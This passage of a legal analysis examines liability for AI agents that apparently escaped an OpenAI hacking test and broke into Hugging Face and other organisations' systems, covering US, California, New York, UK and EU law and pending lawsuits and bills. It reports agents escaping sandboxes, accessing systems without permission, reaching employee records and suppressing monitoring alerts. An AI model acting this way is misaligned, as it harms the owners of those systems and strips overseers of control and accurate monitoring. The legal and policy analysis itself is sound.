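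Only individuals can claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A person could claim if a defective commercial agent erased their family photographs, but a platform could not claim if the agent entered its servers. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025, so a European business would have to sue under the negligence law of its own country.

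### The civil claim under the CFAA

Section 1030(g) of the CFAA lets victims of hacking sue the violator for compensation and an injunction, even if their loss is purely financial. Ordinarily the victim must show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the system, and revenue lost because service was interrupted. Hugging Face's staff wages alone would probably meet the threshold. The company would have two years from the act, or from discovering the damage, to sue.

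But the claim exists only where somebody has violated the Act, so the victim must prove intent, as a prosecutor would. The lower civil standard of proof does not help a victim who has no evidence that anyone at the laboratory intended the access.

In 2001 Congress barred suits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for the "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware or software. The bar was aimed at claims over faulty commercial products, but a laboratory would cite it against any victim who argued that an escaped agent was simply badly built. A federal negligence claim over hacking software would therefore need new legislation.

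### California's AB 316

California Civil Code *§ 1714.46* (2025), enacted by AB 316, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the claimant. Since 1 January 2026, these defendants have not been allowed to argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section's definition of AI covers systems with varying levels of autonomy and does not require the AI to have been released, so an agent still under test is covered.

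Legislators had in mind systems that surprise the people who run them. A California State Assembly committee paper gives AI agents as an example and explains that such systems can produce results that their inputs do not determine in advance.

The section removes one defence but does not create a new ground for suing. A defendant may still offer evidence on causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was partly at fault. If a laboratory's lawyer tells a jury that the laboratory is not responsible because the agent decided by itself to attack the victim, the judge should stop her. She may still argue that nobody could reasonably have expected an agent to behave like that, or that the laboratory had taken every sensible precaution. The forbidden and permitted arguments rest on much the same facts, so judges will have to decide case by case when evidence that the agent's behaviour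 was unexpected amounts to the forbidden defence.

The section would probably make little difference to a well-prepared negligence claim over a hacking test, because an agent's decision was already unlikely to break the chain of causation. It helps more where the harm was unusual and the defendant would otherwise have focused the trial on the agent's mysterious nature.

### The first suit over the Hugging Face attack

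The first test came in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on the 29th over the Hugging Face attack. LASST is seeking a court order, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system "or causes it to be accessed". Only an owner or lessee of the affected system or data can sue under that law directly, and Hugging Face is not a party. LASST therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful business practices and so lets a claimant base a suit on a violation of another statute.

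LASST can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it lost money or property itself. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's claim that staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators and the public about the attack. That may be enough, since in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its mission. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, had not.

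LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents did the hacking. This addresses who accessed Hugging Face, but the computer crime law also requires a person to act "knowingly", and barring one defence does not prove what OpenAI's staff knew. That law attributes a child's conduct to the parent with custody, but it has no similar rule for software. LASST must also fit its own case within AB 316, which refers to harm to the plaintiff. The agents harmed Hugging Face, while LASST lost working hours because it chose to respond.

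The requested order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers through its agents. If a judge granted it in those words, another accidental escape might not breach it.

### The state's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's two main entities, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, in the same court on 16 November 2026. Unlike a private claimant, he does not have to show a financial loss, and he can ask a judge to stop a danger before it hurts anybody else.

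The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during experiments, broke its own policies, and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

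No court has made findings on any of this. OpenAI and the outside investigators had already published some of the facts, including that hundreds of agents joined the attack and that the usual safeguards were off, so those are not really in dispute. The state's accusations about the company's culture, motives and honesty are contested.

At least one detail needs checking against other accounts. The state writes that OpenAI, by its own account, learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. According to OpenAI's published chronology, its staff found the break-in through the company's own monitoring and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, which may explain part of the difference.

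The state also alleges incidents beyond Hugging Face. It says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the software repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation among the alleged targets. The state says agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses in some other organisations' systems. These incidents help the state argue that the danger is continuing.

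One of the state's two legal claims is public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as blocking a road or fouling a river. In California, the interference must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and a public lawyer can sue to have it removed. The state argues that unsafe tests threaten anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments.

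OpenAI could reply that a break-in is a wrong to whoever owns the servers, and that several private wrongs do not add up to a public one. American courts have been wary of applying nuisance law to makers of lawful products. A California trial judge rejected such a claim against opioid manufacturers in 2021. In 2017, however, a state appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from old houses, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing the danger. The case against OpenAI seems to fit nuisance better in one way, since the state is complaining about the company's own activity and not about what customers did with its products. But the state will have difficulty showing that a risk spread across the whole internet is substantial enough when the known damage is modest.

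The other claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta's office had warned the industry about this law before the attack, and *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes the law's language as deliberately broad. The state argues that OpenAI misled users and the public by saying that it tested its models in secure environments under constant supervision. This looks like the state's strongest argument, because it avoids the question of who hacked whom. A court would compare what the company told people with what it was doing, and ask whether the public was likely to be deceived.

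A New Mexico case offers a loose precedent. Stanford Law School reports that in March 2026 Meta was held liable under the state's consumer protection law for misleading people about the safety of its platforms, with $375 million in civil penalties. But the people at risk in that case were Meta's users. Few ChatGPT customers chose the service because of how OpenAI isolates its experimental models, and the company may argue that its statements about isolation were too remote from anything it sold.

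### What the state wants, and OpenAI's reply

The state seeks an injunction against the unlawful practices, an order to abate the nuisance, restitution, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible. The total will depend on how the court counts violations. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But in a 2022 case about surgical implants, a California appeals court approved about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual pieces of misleading marketing, and a similar count of OpenAI's statements could produce a very large total.

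Little of the money would go to the organisations that the agents entered. Restitution returns what a defendant improperly took, and the agents took data and computer time, which are hard to return. The injunction probably matters most. A judge could, for example, order OpenAI to isolate its tests properly, have people monitor them and report escapes promptly. A negligence court would ask about the same precautions, but an injunction could require them before the next escape.

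OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which the state denies.

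The point about other laboratories is a fair comment on whom the state chose to sue, but a weak legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. The court held the tugs' owners liable even though few other owners had fitted radios, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to take proper care. OpenAI's repairs since July help it more, because a judge has less reason to order a company to stop what it has already stopped. The state can answer that OpenAI also made repairs in early July, which held for a day. Boone reports that the state also cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had managed to suppress monitoring alerts.

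Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, dated 12 November 2026. They argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems, and that the companies "must be stopped". Much of their opening argument consists of the companies' own warnings about AI. Those warnings are good evidence that the companies foresaw a danger, but a court asked to restrain an entire industry will want to know which business practice is unlawful and what the order should forbid.

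Bonta wrote about his case again in a newsletter on 22 November. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes his accusation that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", which adds nothing to the complaint. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's answer was not due before mid-December.

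## Laws that place duties on AI developers before release

Criminal law mostly does not cover a laboratory whose agent escapes, and civil law often leaves the victim without compensation. Legislators could copy the tool offence and make it a crime in itself to create or keep a certain kind of program, as Britain did in April 2026 for AI models that generate images of child sexual abuse. They could also punish developers whose carelessness lets a program do harm, as two US senators proposed that October. California, New York and the European Union have instead required developers to assess and report the dangers of their models.

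### Britain's ban on abuse-image generators

Offenders retrain ordinary image-generating models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The images were already illegal in Britain, but the retrained models were not. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a profitable trade in these models and mentions a web page that linked to models of 128 named victims.

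Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The new section makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service. A person can be guilty even if nobody ever generates an image. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, compared with two for making a hacking tool.

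Section 46A requires less fault than section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, under which prosecutors must prove that a supplier at least believed criminal use was likely. Section 46A has no word such as "intending", so a maker's purpose matters only through the phrase "for use", which a court would probably read as the use the maker had in mind. Anyone who possesses or supplies such a model is guilty unless he proves that he did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect, so a careless supplier can be guilty.

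Further defences cover people who received a model unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, and people working to prevent or investigate crime. A website that stores models for its users is not liable if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removes the model promptly after finding out. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty too.

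According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The wording mostly supports this, since a general image model is not made for use in creating abuse images, even if someone can misuse it that way. This limit works much like the "primarily" test in Article 6 of the Budapest Convention.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but section 72 takes effect only when the Secretary of State makes regulations. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that only certain parts of the Act came into force on 29 June. In August the official text still marked section 72, and the matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland, as not in force. The Act also creates offences of making or supplying tools that produce fake intimate images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives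 police guidance on these offences.

Section 46A does not cover hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that escaped from a hacking test. A similar law on hacking probably would not apply either, because it would depend on the agent's purpose, not on how well anyone guarded it.

A similar ban on possessing hacking models would also catch many more innocent people. Hardly anyone has a lawful use for a model trained to make abuse images, so Parliament could ban possession and list a few exceptions. It still had to give ministers the power to let approved organisations hold these models for testing. Many security firms have good reason to own a model trained to break into computers, and each would need an approval or a defence under such a law.

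### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill to hold the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking. Hawley had chaired a Senate hearing on "rogue" agents the day before. The bill would amend the CFAA. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes three main provisions:

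- Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
- Developers would face the same liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that the agent was able to hack.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit the CFAA's hacking offences.

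The provision on operators could mean two things. If an operator must know that the agent will cause damage, prosecutors would face much the same difficulty as now. If the operator need only know that he is running an agent, and be reckless about the damage it might cause, the provision would cover a laboratory that restarts a test in a sandbox it suspects is leaking. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the plan as making users liable for "reckless deployment", which suggests the second meaning.

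The standard of fault for developers is similarly uncertain. Before the announcement, Hawley spoke of liability for reckless design, but "should have known" describes negligence. If 葉's account is accurate, a developer could be criminally liable for failing to take reasonable care, whereas the Model Penal Code requires a gross failure for criminal negligence.

Prosecutors could easily prove that the developer of a leading model knew the model could hack, because these companies measure that ability and publish the results. The case would depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

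The bill as reported would probably cover an agent that escaped from a test, if the bill defines "developer" to include those who have not released their agents. A laboratory testing its own model would be both developer and operator. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to defend restarting its hacking tests on 7 July, and Anthropic would have had a weak defence against a charge of lacking reasonable safeguards if it argued that it did not know the connection was open. An outside testing firm might be liable as an operator.

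The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the bill could not be used to prosecute the 2026 break-ins. The bill also covers only AI agents. A student who carelessly let a conventional worm escape would still not be guilty of reckless damage under the CFAA, while a company that made the same mistake with an agent could be. It is hard to see why a victim's protection should depend on how the software chose its targets.

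The civil part might matter more to victims. If they could bring a federal claim over missing safeguards and count the cost of responding to a break-in as a loss, they would avoid two obstacles that California's AB 316 leaves in place: the CFAA's intent requirement and the rule that usually defeats negligence claims over purely financial losses.

### The arguments over the bill

Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Senator Hawley wants AI developers to face product-liability standards. Hawley argues mainly that agents are products, and that people who make a product recklessly should be held responsible for the damage when it shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency department. He expects companies to take more care if they have to pay for the harm. Senator Murphy would go further and punish executives, possibly with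 prison.

Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor who compared OpenAI's agents to employees, gave a better argument for amending the criminal law. He told the hearing that hacking laws can be difficult to apply because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. Present law also requires knowledge, which a company is less likely to have if it never looks for escapes. A "should have known" standard would give it a reason to look.

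Republicans on the subcommittee mostly worried about China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said that the United States must keep developing its capabilities and not fall behind, and Rick Scott of Florida made a similar point. This is a weak objection to requiring laboratories to keep their tests isolated, because isolation costs little compared with training a leading model. It is a stronger objection to liability for agents that millions of customers use, because a developer might have to defend its safeguards after every break-in.

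The White House prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September, AI company executives signed a commitment to safety values and to several layers of controls and audits. President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke the promise might be embarrassed, and a state could perhaps accuse it of misleading the public, but the promise does not itself give victims grounds to sue.

Another objection is that existing civil law may be enough. Ohm praised the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, as flexible enough for new situations. He said that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both be used against AI companies. But he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, which suggests that he did not think existing law was sufficient. The common law has not been very flexible in some areas, such as its rule against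 recovering purely financial losses.

The most serious objection to criminal liability for negligence is that it would be unfair to defendants. Nobody knows exactly which safeguards are reasonable for a model that can find flaws its developers have never heard of, and a jury would decide only after something had gone wrong. Civil courts routinely judge negligence this way, but a criminal defendant can go to prison. Congress could address this by requiring recklessness for the crime and keeping negligence for civil claims. A laboratory that ignored warnings about its sandbox could still be prosecuted.

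The bill might also affect developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model, so its developer would struggle to show that the safeguards were reasonable. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models. The bill would not ban them, but fear of prosecution could discourage companies from publishing them.

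OpenAI has said it will work with Hawley and others on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but this does not commit it to supporting this bill. In their news release, carried by Targeted News Service, the senators say only that they "announced" the bill, while Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they have introduced it. Neither chamber seems to have voted on it by early December. The current Congress ends at the start of January 2027, when any bill it has not passed will lapse.

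Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat in the House of Representatives, has proposed a rival bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A company attacked by an escaped agent is a third party, but whether the bill would cover the escape depends on whether it applies to agents the developer never released.

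### California's SB 53

California already regulates some unreleased models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts heavier duties on "large" ones, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms.

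SB 53's operative provisions are mostly about publishing and reporting, and the law does not impose a general duty of care. The legislature does state in its findings, reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53* (2025), that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment".

Two of those provisions matter for a model that is never released. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risks from its own use of its models, such as a model evading human oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the legislative analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53*. These summaries are confidential.

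Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the attack on Hugging Face did not appear to qualify. The Act lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
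- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Nobody died or was injured in July, and the known harm to Hugging Face was far below these thresholds.

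The fourth kind of incident is the hardest for OpenAI to rule out. The law excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED describes the exclusion more broadly, reporting that it expressly covers the type of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But ExploitGym measured hacking, not deception, so if the agents hid what they were doing from OpenAI's monitoring, the state could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and attacking another company's servers to learn how a test was scored might not be enough.

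A developer could also be liable for breaking its own framework, even if the escape was not a reportable incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies but does not make that claim under SB 53. According to ZwillGen, SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them. This approach does less to constrain a company whose framework promises little.

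Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that the work was not finished. Lawmakers could close the reporting gap fairly easily by requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to another party's system. A report would not compensate the victim, but it might help one that has not noticed the break-in. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed.

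### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

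The version of the Act that the legislature first passed treated autonomous action by a model without a user's request as a safety incident if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An escaped agent comes close to that description. The amendments brought the Act much closer to California's law, so for similar reasons it probably would not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

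### The EU AI Act's exclusion for research and testing

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, largely exempts unreleased systems. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. A separate exclusion covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. These exclusions are meant to let laboratories experiment without completing paperwork for products that may never exist.

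The exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and companies must still obey other EU law while they test. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A developer that thought its agent was in a sandbox was not running such a trial, so the exclusion probably still applies even if the agent escaped and reached real servers.

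A company may also lose the exclusion's protection by releasing the model. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those that arise during development, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for these duties, and they can learn this before training ends.

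The two OpenAI models in the July attack might therefore fall under different rules. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so OpenAI could not easily describe it as awaiting release, although it could argue that the unrestricted version in the test was a separate experiment. OpenAI never meant to release the research model, which fits the exclusion much better. It would be odd if OpenAI had to report one model's part in the attack but not the other's.

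The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. A fine would punish the company for failing to manage or report a risk, but the Act does not make the company liable to the organisation its agent entered.

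### Product claims and emergency shutdowns

Hawley's earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, responded to harm from products people already use. He and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) quotes Hawley comparing AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. The bill would classify AI systems as products and, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, create a federal right to bring product liability claims over them. It would probably not help the victim of an escaped agent, because the laboratory would not have supplied the agent to anyone.

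The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is better suited to cases where a model escapes. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. According to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), an article republished by Lieu's office, the bill would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model. Companies would have to build the means to do so and report incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power.

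Possible grounds for a shutdown order include loss of control over a model, and attempts by a model to hide its abilities or avoid being shut down. The July escape could plausibly have counted as loss of control. But OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until a week after they had finished, so an order to shut them down would have come too late.
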